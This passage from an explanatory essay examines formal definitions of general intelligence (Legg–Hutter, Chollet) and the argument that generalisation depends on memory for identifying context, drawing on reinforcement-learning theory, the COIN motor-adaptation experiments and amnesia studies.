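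Leike and Hutter regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Requiring a short translator to and from a standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard, and unnatural machines may still meet the requirement. For example, one of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes AIXI follow a set policy unless its expected reward falls to a chosen minimum. If that minimum is 0.001, programs written for the ordinary machine need only ten extra bits to run on the unnatural one. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist.

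Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machine was simple. That seems plausible for an agent that does well nearly everywhere, because its score depends little on how the environments are weighted. Current AI systems are uneven, however, so the choice of machine implicitly favours some tasks over others. This raises the same problem as the verbal definitions, which is deciding whose preferred tasks to use.

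Some critics reject the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but does not accept Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

No computer can calculate Υ exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell which of those will eventually produce an answer and which will run for ever. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition, not a test. They suggest that a test could use a large random sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

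### No free lunch

A sum over every computable environment is about as broad as a measure can be, but breadth of this kind has a limit. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by its performance on another. Goldfeder and colleagues used this theorem to argue against generality.

Their proof is about optimisation, but the same idea is easiest to see in prediction. A lamp flashes three times, each time red or green. An observer sees the first two flashes and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, and if all of them are equally likely, two reds are followed by red as often as by green. An observer who always predicts that the second colour will repeat is right in four of the eight sequences. So is one who always predicts a change, or one who ignores the first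 two flashes and always predicts red.

Remembering the first two flashes doesn't help here, because memory helps only if the future has something in common with the past, and averaging equally over all possible sequences removes anything they might share. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out, no free lunch theorems in machine learning assume that the examples a system has seen don't change the odds on unseen ones.

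Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to Υ, because their environments do not have equal weights. A lamp that is always red has a shorter program than one that flashes erratically, so it gets more weight, and an observer who has noticed the pattern does better than one who has not. Later proofs support them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that if simple problems get more weight, some learning methods are better than others on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds the same for optimisation when there are enough possible solutions, though the advantage may be small.

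These results concern averages, and a learner that does well on average can still fail completely on some tasks. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails on some task that another learner can master, however the tasks are weighted. For any computer program that predicts the lamp's next colour, someone can write a second program that runs the first and then makes the lamp flash the other colour. The first program would always be wrong, but a predictor with the second program built in would always be right.

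A system is general only over some class of tasks, and someone has to choose the class or how to weight its tasks. Chollet accepts this and concludes that researchers should state the scope of the intelligence they want to measure. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can swim across a lake or climb Everest, although human bodies evolved for neither, but fitness would not help anyone on the surface of Venus. Likewise, people are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but they are worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route.

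Chollet therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all possible minds on a single scale, and would measure AI on tasks that matter to people. This makes the choice of tasks open to inspection, whereas in Υ part of that choice is hidden in the choice of reference machine.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

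intelligence = the average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience).

*Skill* is the level of performance the system must reach in the test. Chollet expresses the other three quantities in terms of the shortest program that reaches this level. Suppose that for some task this program is 1,000 bits long.

*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program that is still missing when one has both the shortest program that does best in training and the system as its developers built it. If 400 of the 1,000 bits are missing, the difficulty is 0.4. If behaviour that was ideal in training is also good enough in the test, the difficulty is 0. *Priors* are the share of the program that the system contained at the start, so 200 relevant bits give 0.2. Knowledge unrelated to the task hardly counts. *Experience* is the relevant information that the system receives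 at each step of training and did not already have. Chollet adds this up over the steps and divides the total by the same 1,000 bits.

The simplified form leaves out several parts of Chollet's measure. The full formula also weights each task by how much the people doing the measuring value it. It accounts for the different courses of training that could bring a system to the required skill, and how likely each is, so a system that succeeds only occasionally scores lower. Chollet also gives a second version for the highest skill a system can reach.

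Suppose two systems learn the returns desk and both finish with a skill of 0.9. For both, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 and the priors are 0.2. The first needed experience of 0.3, and the second 0.7.

- First system: 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.72
- Second system: 0.9 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.40

Both would get the same mark on a final exam, but by Chollet's measure the first is nearly twice as intelligent. He says systems should be compared at equal skill, because efficiency means little if one of them never becomes very skilled.

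The two formulas differ most in how they score a system with all its answers built in. Leike and Hutter show that a long enough finite table of AIXI's first actions can score arbitrarily close to AIXI itself. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of consequence. If a gigantic table of ready-made answers works in a wide range of environments, they "simply do not care" how it does so. The same table scores almost nothing under Chollet's formula, because its developers supplied the solutions and it doesn't need to generalise.

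Chollet's formula cannot be calculated exactly either, since it also relies on shortest programs, whose lengths again depend on a reference machine. In practice, the priors may be the bigger problem. Chollet thinks it is generally impractical to measure them in full and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. It is hard to see how a tester could meet that condition when comparing a person with a language model trained on much of the internet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet built on his definition, may measure aptitude for a single class of abstract puzzle. One could accept this criticism of the tests and still keep the formula.

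### A fast learner that forgets

Chollet thinks that generalisation needs memory, and illustrates this with points on a line. A program learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and the point 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fit both points is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

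One example cannot show that keeping the data is always better. If −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have done better. But a program that has discarded the old points can never reinterpret them, and Chollet claims that preparing for an uncertain future means storing information that looks useless now.

Chollet's formula gives little credit for retaining what was learned after training ends. He separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, and only the skill program is tested, in a frozen state. For simplicity, he also has the system start each new task with a blank memory, though he notes that the scheme could be extended to lifelong learning. A system that forgets overnight could therefore get full marks for any task it learns in a day, as long as the tester copies its skill program before it forgets.

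Forgetting lowers the score when training lasts longer than a day. Suppose the first system on the returns desk took in half its experience on Monday and half on Tuesday, 0.15 each day. If it forgot Monday's lesson overnight, it would need that lesson again on Tuesday, and the information would count as new both times. Its total experience would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, and its score would fall from 0.72 to about 0.55. If the job required more than the system could learn in one day, the system would never reach the required skill and would score zero for that task.

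In Legg and Hutter's terms, the forgetful expert is an agent whose actions depend only on the current day's part of its history. It loses reward in environments where it needs information from an earlier day. For example, an environment might show the agent a symbol at the start and reward it only for repeating the symbol a year later. A short program can specify this environment, so the environment's weight is not negligible. If the third environment in the table were of this kind, and the forgetful expert scored 0 there and 0.8 in each of the others, its weighted total would fall from 0.7 to 0.6, which is still higher than the specialist's.

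How much forgetting lowers the agent's score across all environments depends on the reference machine and on how many cycles fit into a day. Some environments give almost all of their reward early. For example, the environment that rewards alternating between up and down halves the reward with each cycle, so the agent can get nearly all of it in the first dozen cycles, long before it forgets anything.

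A practical test based on either formula would probably miss much of the problem. Legg and Hutter point out that a tester who runs through environments in order of length has to reset the agent between them, so that it can't learn the order of the test. Chollet's blank start has the same effect. But in Legg and Hutter's Υ, a single environment can be as long as a career. If it has a year on the returns desk followed by a year in purchasing, an agent that carries lessons from one to the other earns more reward. In Chollet's formula as written, returns and purchasing are separate tasks, and lessons don't carry over unless the tester defines the two as one task.

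Language models with fixed weights are hard to classify in Chollet's scheme. His example of an intelligent system is a procedure that trains a neural network, and the finished network is only the skill program. A released model would then be a product of intelligence but not intelligent itself. If one instead counts the model and its context window together as the learning system, that system may learn very efficiently, but only until the session ends.

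## The argument that generalisation depends on identifying context through memory

An employee who remembers Monday's warning about the lamp will answer Tuesday's message correctly, and one who goes by the wording alone will not. Several writers on AI think that much of intelligent behaviour is like this, and that a machine without the right memory therefore cannot be generally intelligent. They put it in different ways, but the full argument has five steps:

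1. Acting well in a new situation means reusing something one has learned.
2. The same input can call for different responses in different contexts.
3. So one has to identify the context in order to reuse the right thing.
4. The present input often does not reveal the context.
5. So one has to draw on memory, both of what has just happened and of earlier contexts.

The claim about reuse follows from the no free lunch results, because experience doesn't help in a situation that has nothing in common with earlier ones. An agent can reuse something very abstract, such as a way of checking its work, and some of what it reuses may be inborn or built in.

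*Contextual inference through flexible integration of environmental features and behavioural outcomes* describes two ways the present input can fail to reveal the context. The input may be unreliable because noise or other features obscure it, as with a badly printed safety notice, which may become clear on a second reading. It may also be incomplete because the decisive feature is somewhere else or appears only over a sequence of observations. Tuesday's message is incomplete in this way, so rereading it will not reveal that the lamp is dangerous. *Structuring the World*, a review of how people learn the structure of their surroundings, adds that people rarely know for certain whether the context has changed or whether they have met the current one before.

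### Who has made it

*Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, Steve Newman's GPT-4-era essay on Second Thoughts, comes closest to making the whole argument. Newman describes a man whose cable box has died and who has to arrange for someone to let the technician in the next afternoon. The man remembers that the last technician who came in the afternoon had trouble parking, so he decides to ask his wife to take their car to work. To make that decision, he had to connect the broken box with a technician, the technician with a car, and the car with a parking space. The memory of the parking trouble came to mind even though he would hardly have known to search for it.

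In Newman's other main example, a language model almost certainly already had the fact it needed. A Microsoft researcher gave it an online shop's sales figures, which were flat from October to February except for a rise in December. He added that the shop had run an advertisement in early December and asked whether the advertisement was likely to have caused the rise. The model answered that it was, and did not mention that people buy more in December every year. Newman thinks the model had difficulty picking out that fact from everything it had learned.

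He concluded that long-term memory has to be part of a model's architecture and training, as attention already is. (Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to pick out the parts of its context window that matter for the next word.) Some of his reasons are out of date. For example, he thought a chatbot whose memory was a growing log of its chats could not manage a to-do list, because it could never delete a finished item. Many harnesses now let a model edit its own notes, but editing notes does not help it recognise that a question about an advertisement is also a question about Christmas.

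Seth Herd's *Real AGI* uses that name only for systems that reason, reflect on their own thinking, act independently and learn continuously from experience. Herd argues that full generality more or less implies all of these, because people can think about anything with some success, and a system can think about topics outside its training set only if it learns while in use. He counts at least four kinds of continuous learning in people: working memory, episodic memory, the learning of facts and habits, and learning from reward. In a language model, the last two would mean changing the weights during use. He considers a searchable store of text a poor version of episodic memory. By his count, the language-model agents of the time had "one and a fraction" of the four kinds. Herd's argument from generality to memory is shorter than Newman's, since he says little about recognising which situation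 one is in. A simpler reply is therefore available against Herd, that the makers could retrain the system whenever a new topic came up.

In a 2026 column for Irish Tech News, David Stephen argues that AGI will need a new memory architecture because digital memory keeps its entries separate. He believes that the brain collects what a violet door, a green door and a wooden door have in common, because it would respond too slowly if it had to visit a separate memory of each. He offers no experiments, and he overlooks what training does. An image classifier that can sort photographs it has never seen has also stored what its training photographs have in common, even though they were separate files.

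### What memory is worth in a simple case

None of these writers shows how much a system loses without memory, but one can calculate it for a very small world. An agent sees the same screen ten times and must press one of two buttons each time. A coin toss before the first trial selects context A or context B for all ten trials. The left button is always correct in context A, and the right button is always correct in context B.

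Without memory, the agent gets half of its answers right on average, whatever it does. If it always presses left, it scores ten out of ten in context A and zero in context B. If it presses at random, it scores about five in either. Analysing the screen more intelligently won't raise the average, because the screen contains no information about the context.

Now suppose the agent finds out after each trial whether it was right, and remembers the result. It has to guess on the first trial, when its expected score is 0.5, but it gets the other nine right. Its expected average score is (0.5 + 9) ÷ 10 = 0.95.

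Feedback is rarely perfect, so suppose that it is right only 80% of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each context. If the first signal points to A, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

P(A) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

If the next signal also points to A, the belief rises to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If it points to B, the belief falls back to 0.5. An agent that always acts on its belief, and tosses a coin when the signals balance, gets these average scores over the ten trials:

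| What the agent remembers | Feedback always right | Feedback right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The latest signal only | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| All signals so far | 0.95 | 0.87 |

A longer memory helps only when the feedback is noisy. Even then, the agent can keep a running count of how many more signals have pointed to A than to B, without remembering each one. That count is enough to apply Bayes' rule here. So the example shows that the agent needs memory, but not that it needs episodic memory.

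It also casts some doubt on the claim that an agent has to identify the context. The agent that remembers only the latest signal repeats its last action if it seemed to work, and otherwise switches. A machine could follow this rule without representing contexts, and with perfect feedback it would do as well as any agent could. The argument therefore works only if "identify" is used in a weak sense, where an agent identifies the context if past events change its behaviour in the right way.

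The value of memory also depends on how long the context lasts. If someone tossed the coin again before every trial, yesterday's outcome would give no information about today's context, and all three agents would score 0.5.

### Unseen environments

In the two-button world, the screen doesn't show the context. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that a similar problem can arise even when the input contains everything the agent needs. RL is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error.

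They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always marks the otters clearly. In the training zoos the robot learns to read the maps perfectly, so reading the map is the best strategy there. But it has seen only a few maps, so it may misread a new one even though the otters are clearly marked. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

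Ghosh and colleagues express this idea using Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the agent's action determine how likely each outcome is. An agent that knows the process and can see the whole state gains nothing by remembering earlier events. In a *partially observed* Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, so memory can help.

Training data D usually fits more than one environment M. After training, an ideal learner would assign each of them a probability, P(M | D). An *epistemic POMDP* is a hypothetical decision problem in which each episode takes place in an environment drawn at random from this distribution. The agent sees the environment's state but not which environment it is in. The problem is called "epistemic" because it is only partially observable due to the agent's lack of knowledge, even though the real environment may be fully observable.

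If J(π) is the reward that an agent with policy π can expect in the imaginary game, and J_M(π) its expected reward in environment M, then

J(π) = the average of J_M(π) over all M, weighted by P(M | D).

The right-hand side is also the agent's expected reward in the real, unseen environment, if the learner started with reasonable probabilities. So the policy that does best in the imaginary game is the one that generalises best. The best policy in a POMDP generally uses the agent's history, which is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

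Their simplest experiment used pictures of clothes. An agent had to name the item in each picture and kept guessing until it was right, losing a point for every wrong guess. For example, it might assign a new picture an 80% chance of being a shirt and a 20% chance of being a coat.

- An agent that remembers its guesses says "shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat". It makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average.
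- An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities. It says "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.
- An agent that always gives its most likely answer says "shirt" for ever if the picture shows a coat.

A standard learning algorithm produced the last of these. It had found the right answer for every training picture, so repeating an answer did no harm there. On new pictures, it did worse than two versions that had done just as well in training: one that guessed at random after its first mistake, and one that eliminated wrong answers as it went.

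This is the strongest form of the argument from context to memory, because it derives the need for memory from the limits of training data. But it applies less widely than the five steps suggest. If one policy is best in every environment that the agent thinks possible, the agent can follow it without identifying which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues add that this condition is hard to relax, because a policy that is best in most of the possible environments can still do very badly on average. An agent that gets only one guess also doesn't need to remember its guesses, which is why ordinary image classifiers generalise well without such a memory.

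In their larger experiments, Ghosh and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested them on new levels. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalises them for disagreeing and then combines them. It clearly beat a standard method in three of the games and matched it in the fourth. These results support taking uncertainty into account, but they do not show how much memory would have added, because LEEP was derived for policies without memory and the experiments did not test it.

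The zookeeper looks through the windows, and so gets the information from the zoo instead of from earlier experience. The five steps leave out this option. An employee who had forgotten the warning about the lamp could likewise check every product against a list of recalls before replying. This would work, but she would still have to remember that recalls exist, and checking everything takes time.

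### A context one has never met

The agent with two buttons knew from the start that there were two contexts. People often meet contexts they have not encountered before, so a model of contextual inference has to assign some probability to the current context being new.

A common way of doing this is the *Chinese restaurant process*, named after an imaginary restaurant where each new customer is more likely to join a table the more people already sit there, but has some chance of starting a new one. *Compositional clustering in task structure learning* uses it to model generalisation as working out which group a context belongs to, without fixing the number of groups in advance. All the contexts in a group share the same rules.

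Suppose that a temporary clerk has worked at nine shops, of which six replaced broken goods and three gave refunds. Before she starts at a tenth, the process gives

- probability of a familiar policy = (number of shops that had it) ÷ (9 + α)
- probability of an unfamiliar policy = α ÷ (9 + α).

α sets how readily she expects a new policy. If α is 1, she gives a probability of 0.6 to replacements, 0.3 to refunds and 0.1 to a policy she has never seen. A policy's popularity depends only on how many shops had it, so five years at one shop add no more to it than a week at another.

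On her first morning, the manager tells her to ask each customer for the name of a local repairer. She thinks the chance of this instruction is 0.01 in a shop that replaces goods, 0.02 in one that gives refunds and 0.2 in one with an unfamiliar policy. Multiplying these by her starting probabilities gives 0.006, 0.006 and 0.02. The unfamiliar policy's share of the total is 0.02 ÷ 0.032, or about 0.63, so she now thinks it more likely than not that this shop has an unfamiliar policy.

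Psychologists use the same mathematics in theories of *latent causes*, the hidden contexts that a learner infers to explain what it observes. In *The computational nature of memory modification*, the learner infers a new cause when the causes it knows fail to predict what happens. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes an animal that has learned to expect a shock after a light and then sees the light many times without a shock. In older theories, the animal gradually lowers its estimate of the danger. In a latent-cause theory, it may instead assign some probability to a new context in which the light is harmless. It learns a separate estimate for that context and keeps the old one for when the danger returns. Experiments are needed to show whether real animals do this, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* reports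 a case of forgetting that latent-cause models do not explain.

A learner that keeps old estimates separate has an advantage over one that overwrites them, but it has to store every context and search through them. Recognising a context as new is also not enough to know what to do in it. The clerk still has to ask the manager, or fall back on what all nine shops had in common, such as answering politely and checking the order number.

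### Generalising without a record of contexts

A lot of generalisation relies on knowledge that one can use without identifying a context, such as what the nine shops had in common. A child who has learned to add can work out 4,817 + 2,962 even if she has never seen the two numbers together. She does not have to recall a lesson or decide which situation she is in. People also recognise a chair of an unfamiliar design without thinking about where they have seen other chairs.

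These cases work because the right response hardly ever varies with context. Even arithmetic has exceptions, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, but the question usually makes it obvious that it is about time. So one has to identify the context only in tasks where the right response varies with it, and the argument shows only that some generalisation depends on memory.

For AGI, "some" may be enough, because most definitions require human breadth, and in human work the right response often depends on something that happened earlier. A clerk who could add and recognise furniture, but could not keep track of which customers had already had a refund, would be unable to do a large part of her job.

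A defender of the stronger claim can reply that the child's skill is itself a memory, since she learned to add and her brain has retained it. This is true, but a language model's weights also retain what it has learned. In this sense every released model already has a memory, so the argument cannot show that those models lack anything. The argument criticises current AI only if "memory" means memory that a system acquires during use, and under that definition the child's addition is again a counterexample.

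The two kinds of memory can work together. *Reconciling shared versus context-specific information in a neural network model* presents LCNet, a network whose weights store what different tasks have in common. A separate module gives each context that the network infers its own code. In the returns desk example, the weights would store how to understand a complaint, and the module would track whether the product had been recalled. In simulations, LCNet learned the shared structure without new learning overwriting what it had already learned.

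People can also acquire knowledge during use without remembering the occasions when they learned it. A draft expansion of the definition, in the comments under *Real AGI*, points out that a person who has lost episodic memory to brain damage can still use new knowledge if it is repeated. However, repetition is slow, and it would not help with the manager's warning about the lamp, which the staff heard once.

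### Too much detail

A learner that files every experience separately may never see what they have in common, so storing more is not always better. If the clerk's α were 81 instead of 1, she would give a 90% probability that the tenth shop's policy was unlike any of the others, and would start almost from nothing even if she remembered all nine shops perfectly. If α were 0.01, that probability would be about 0.1%, and she would need much stronger evidence to be convinced that she had met an unfamiliar policy. The best setting depends on how much shops differ.

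*Learning to Represent a Multi-Context Environment* suggests that storing a past context seems unnecessary if it has little or no chance of coming back. Chollet argued the opposite, because one cannot know in advance which information will be useful. His advice is right if storage and search require no resources, but a system that kept every context would eventually have trouble finding the current one.

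This objection is to keeping everything, which the argument from context does not require. The agent with two buttons kept a single number, but it knew in advance which contexts were possible, and so what to count. A learner that does not know this has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter, and any summary may leave out the detail that would later have identified a context.

### Finding the right memory

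The most serious difficulty is that the argument seems circular. An employee has to remember the manager's warning to recognise that Tuesday's message is about a dangerous lamp. But she has to pick out the warning from everything else she remembers, and it is relevant only because the lamp is dangerous. If she needs the memory to identify the context and the context to find the memory, it is unclear how she can begin.

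This is a form of the *frame problem*. Early AI researchers encountered it when they tried to describe in logic what an action leaves unchanged. If a robot moves a cup, the colour of the walls and almost everything else will stay the same, but a program that reasons by strict logic needs all of this spelled out. Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of how a mind finds the few facts that matter without first examining all the others.

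Newman's cable box shows why matching on similarity may be too crude. It is useful to remember that the last technician had trouble parking, but not that his name was Chip. Both memories are about a technician's visit, so a search for similar memories might well return either. Second Thoughts also points out that the problem grows with the size of the memory. If a search accepts one in every thousand irrelevant notes, it will return about three useless notes from a store of 3,000, but about 3,000 from a store of three million.

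One reply is that contextual inference avoids circularity by scoring every candidate context, so it does not have to choose one before it begins. In the two-button world, the agent compared both contexts with the evidence and used the resulting probabilities to decide between them. This works well for two contexts or ten, but comparing every message with all of an agent's past experience would be very slow.

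Cues can narrow the search. *Learning to Represent a Multi-Context Environment* describes how features that occur together with a context can serve as an index to it, so that encountering a feature brings back what one learned in that context. If the employee noted the lamp's model number on Monday, seeing the number on Tuesday's order will lead her to the warning without any judgement about danger. Indexing fails when the cue is missing or when nobody guessed in advance that it would matter. For example, the man with the broken cable box would not have indexed his memory of the parking trouble under "cable".

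A learner can also get better at judging relevance. *When Memories Get Good* reports that language models used to bring up notes where they did not belong, and that newer ones do so less. In one informal comparison, Claude ignored an irrelevant "apple note", while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. This is one user's experience, but it suggests that two models with access to the same note can use it very differently. The difference must then come from the models themselves, most likely from what they learned in training.

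That answers the charge of circularity, but it also weakens the argument. A model can use a rough sense of relevance in its weights to find a memory, then use the memory to work out the context. But recognising that an old note is relevant to a new message is already a kind of generalisation. Memory therefore cannot fully explain how a system generalises, because the system has to generalise to some extent before it can use its memory well. More storage, for example, would not have given the model that overlooked Christmas the better sense of relevance it needed.

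### Necessary, sufficient and human-like memory

People who say that AGI depends on memory may mean that memory is necessary for it, that memory is sufficient, or that the memory must work as it does in humans. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

In *What is Intelligence?*, Fyshe (2025) defends the claim that memory is necessary, writing that a system which can only react to its surroundings may behave in complex ways but is not intelligent. The two-button world gives this view some mathematical support, since no agent without memory can average more than 0.5 there. The proof covers only tasks in which the context is hidden and lasts for some time. It also doesn't require the memory to be inside the agent. If the screen displayed the result of the previous trial, an agent with no memory of its own would do as well as one that remembered the latest signal.

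The expert that forgets overnight therefore has enough memory for some of these tasks. It would do well with the two buttons if it finished all ten trials in one day. It would fail with the lamp, because the warning came on Monday and the message on Tuesday. How long a memory has to last depends on how long contexts last, which can be years in human jobs.

Hardly anyone claims that memory is sufficient for intelligence. Fyshe points out that Wikipedia holds a huge amount of information and can be searched efficiently, but nobody would call it intelligent. She also requires learning, generalisation and adaptability, and says that even a system with all four might not be intelligent. Herd also requires reasoning, reflection and autonomy. Stephen comes closest to treating memory as sufficient, since he defines intelligence as the use of memory for desired outcomes, but using memory in this way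 takes all the abilities that Wikipedia lacks. An agent that recorded every signal in the two-button world and then ignored the record would still score 0.5.

Proponents and critics differ most over whether memory must be human-like. Stephen wants machines to store information as he thinks the brain does. Newman does not insist on copying the brain, but he doubts that notes and databases can serve as adequate memory. He compares a model that relies on them to a person whose assistant has to read out every fact, word by word, whenever it is needed. By contrast, *When Memories Get Good* predicts that ordinary written notes will become quite useful for continual learning over 2026 and 2027, as models get better at using them.

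The formal version of the argument does not support the claim about human-like memory. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the best policy generally depends on what has happened so far, but that record can be kept in a notebook as well as in a brain. Newman's comparison with the assistant is about efficiency, and a slow memory can still produce the right answer. His better objection is that the man with the cable box never thought of looking anything up. A system that relies on notes has to consult them even when nothing in front of it suggests that it should, unless somebody builds a harness that searches them every time.

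## Experiments on people and animals

If generalisation depends on using memory to identify the context, people who have learned two responses to the same situation should switch between them as their estimate of the context changes, and people who lose their memory should generalise badly. Experiments on how people adjust their movements support the first prediction well. Evidence for the second is mixed, because many patients with amnesia can still learn categories and general facts.

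### Reaching against a robot arm

In *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021), people held the handle of a robot arm and reached for a target 12 cm away. On some trials the robot pushed the hand sideways, with more force the faster the hand moved. With practice, people learned to push back. To measure how much they had adapted, the researchers sometimes confined the hand to a straight channel and recorded how hard it pressed against the walls. Someone who still expects a push will press against the wall even when the robot isn't pushing.

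Eight people made 50 ordinary reaches, then 125 with a push to one side (say, the left), then 15 with a push to the right. The last 15 undid nearly all of their adaptation. They then made 150 reaches in the channel, where they had no errors to learn from. For a while, they pressed against the wall as if the push to the left had returned, an effect psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*.

The older explanation is that people have a fast learning process and a slow one, whose outputs always add together. Suppose that after the 15 reaches, the slow process still resists the leftward push with a strength of 0.4, while the fast process has learned the new push and contributes −0.4, so the total is zero. A few reaches later, the fast process has faded to −0.1 and the slow one only to 0.35. The total is now 0.25, so the old adaptation seems to have come back.

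Heald and colleagues explain it by contextual inference. Their model, COIN, has a separate memory for each context. Each memory holds an estimate of the force in that context and the uncertainty about it, with no record of individual reaches. The model goes through the same steps on every reach:

1. Before the movement, it calculates the probability of each known context and of a new one. It uses what happened on earlier reaches and any cue that is present. For example, *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation* describes someone who judges from an object's size and texture whether it will be heavy.
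2. It averages the responses stored in the memories, weighted by these probabilities, and uses the average to control the movement.
3. After the movement, it revises the probabilities to take account of the force it met.
4. It updates every memory in proportion to the revised probability of its context. The more probable a new context has become, the more likely the model is to create a memory for it.
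5. It uses the revised probabilities as the starting point for the next reach.

The output in step 2 is the sum of p(j) × x(j) over all contexts, where p(j) is the probability of context *j* before the movement and x(j) is the response stored for that context. The table gives invented numbers for spontaneous recovery and leaves out the small probability of a new context.

| Context | Stored response | Probability after the 15 opposite pushes | Probability some reaches later |
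|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Push to the left | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Push to the right | −1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Output | | 0 | 0.5 |

The output rises from 0 to 0.5, although none of the stored responses has changed. Heald and colleagues call this *apparent learning*, to distinguish it from *proper learning*, in which a memory changes. In the channel, the hand goes straight whatever the person does, so the model defaults to the push that has occurred most often.

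Another eight people did the same experiment, except that the robot pushed left again on the third and fourth of the final 150 reaches. The two-speed model predicts a recovery that quickly fades. COIN predicts a strong and lasting one, because the two pushes are good evidence that the old context is back. People's adaptation returned strongly and lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN also fitted the data better for six of the eight people in each group, after a penalty for having seven adjustable parameters instead of five. The groups were small, but the two models predict different kinds of recovery, so the lasting recovery is stronger evidence for COIN than the better fit.

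Working memory may be involved too. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, giving people a working memory task during a similar procedure also brought the old adaptation back. Heald and colleagues suggest that working memory holds the current estimate of the context, and that people fall back on the most common context if the task disrupts that estimate.

### Which memory changes

According to COIN, the inferred context also determines how much each memory changes. To test this, Heald and colleagues trained 24 people in two contexts. Each participant moved either the left or the right end of a virtual bar to a target, and the end they were moving was a cue to which way the robot would push.

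The researchers then sometimes paired a cue with the wrong push. They measured the memory for the first context just before and just after a single reach. Before training, neither the cue nor the push significantly affected how much this memory changed. After training, it changed most when both pointed to the first context, least when both pointed to the second, and an intermediate amount when they disagreed. This fits gradual updating but doesn't quite prove it, because a learner that always picked one context at random and updated only that memory might give similar averages.

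COIN also reproduced three older results from other laboratories, using the parameters it had for these 40 people. One is that people learn a push faster the second time. In COIN, this happens because they expect the familiar push more and so recall the old memory sooner, although it looks like a higher learning rate.

COIN explains these experiments well, but other models explain parts of the same evidence without contextual inference. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* uses the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which cues gain or lose strength according to how wrong the learner's prediction was. The paper states that its version does not explain spontaneous recovery, though a model with several learning speeds can. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* proposes another model, which, like COIN, updates several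 processes in parallel and can change without immediately affecting behaviour.

*Structuring the World* reports spontaneous and evoked recovery in many kinds of learning besides reaching. Heald and colleagues compare the evoked recovery they found to reinstatement in conditioning, where an animal that has stopped fearing a signal fears it again after a reminder of the original danger.

The reaching experiments don't establish much about generalisation to new tasks, since people were mostly returning to pushes they had already felt. They also don't show that episodic memory is needed, because COIN explains the behaviour with a running estimate for each context, much as the agent with two buttons needed only a count.

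### Learning categories without remembering the examples

People with amnesia have trouble forming new memories of events, often because of damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. If generalisation depended on remembering particular experiences, people with amnesia should find it hard to classify things they have not seen before.

Knowlton and Squire tested this in 1993 with patterns of nine dots, in an experiment described in *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory* (Palmeri and Flanery, 1999). Patients and controls looked at 40 patterns, all heavily distorted versions of one prototype that they did not see. They then had to say whether new patterns belonged to the same category. Of the 84 test trials, 44 showed the prototype or distortions of it and 40 showed random patterns. In a separate recognition test, people saw five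 random patterns eight times each and later had to pick them out from five new ones.

Patients with amnesia recognised old patterns significantly worse than controls did. But they classified 59.9% of new patterns correctly, which was not significantly different from the controls' score. E.P., a patient with profound amnesia, classified 61.1% correctly but recognised old patterns no better than chance. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain learns categories through a separate system from the one that remembers individual examples.

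*Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* found a similar pattern with strings of letters that followed hidden rules. Thirteen patients were as good as 14 controls at judging whether new strings followed the rules, but worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

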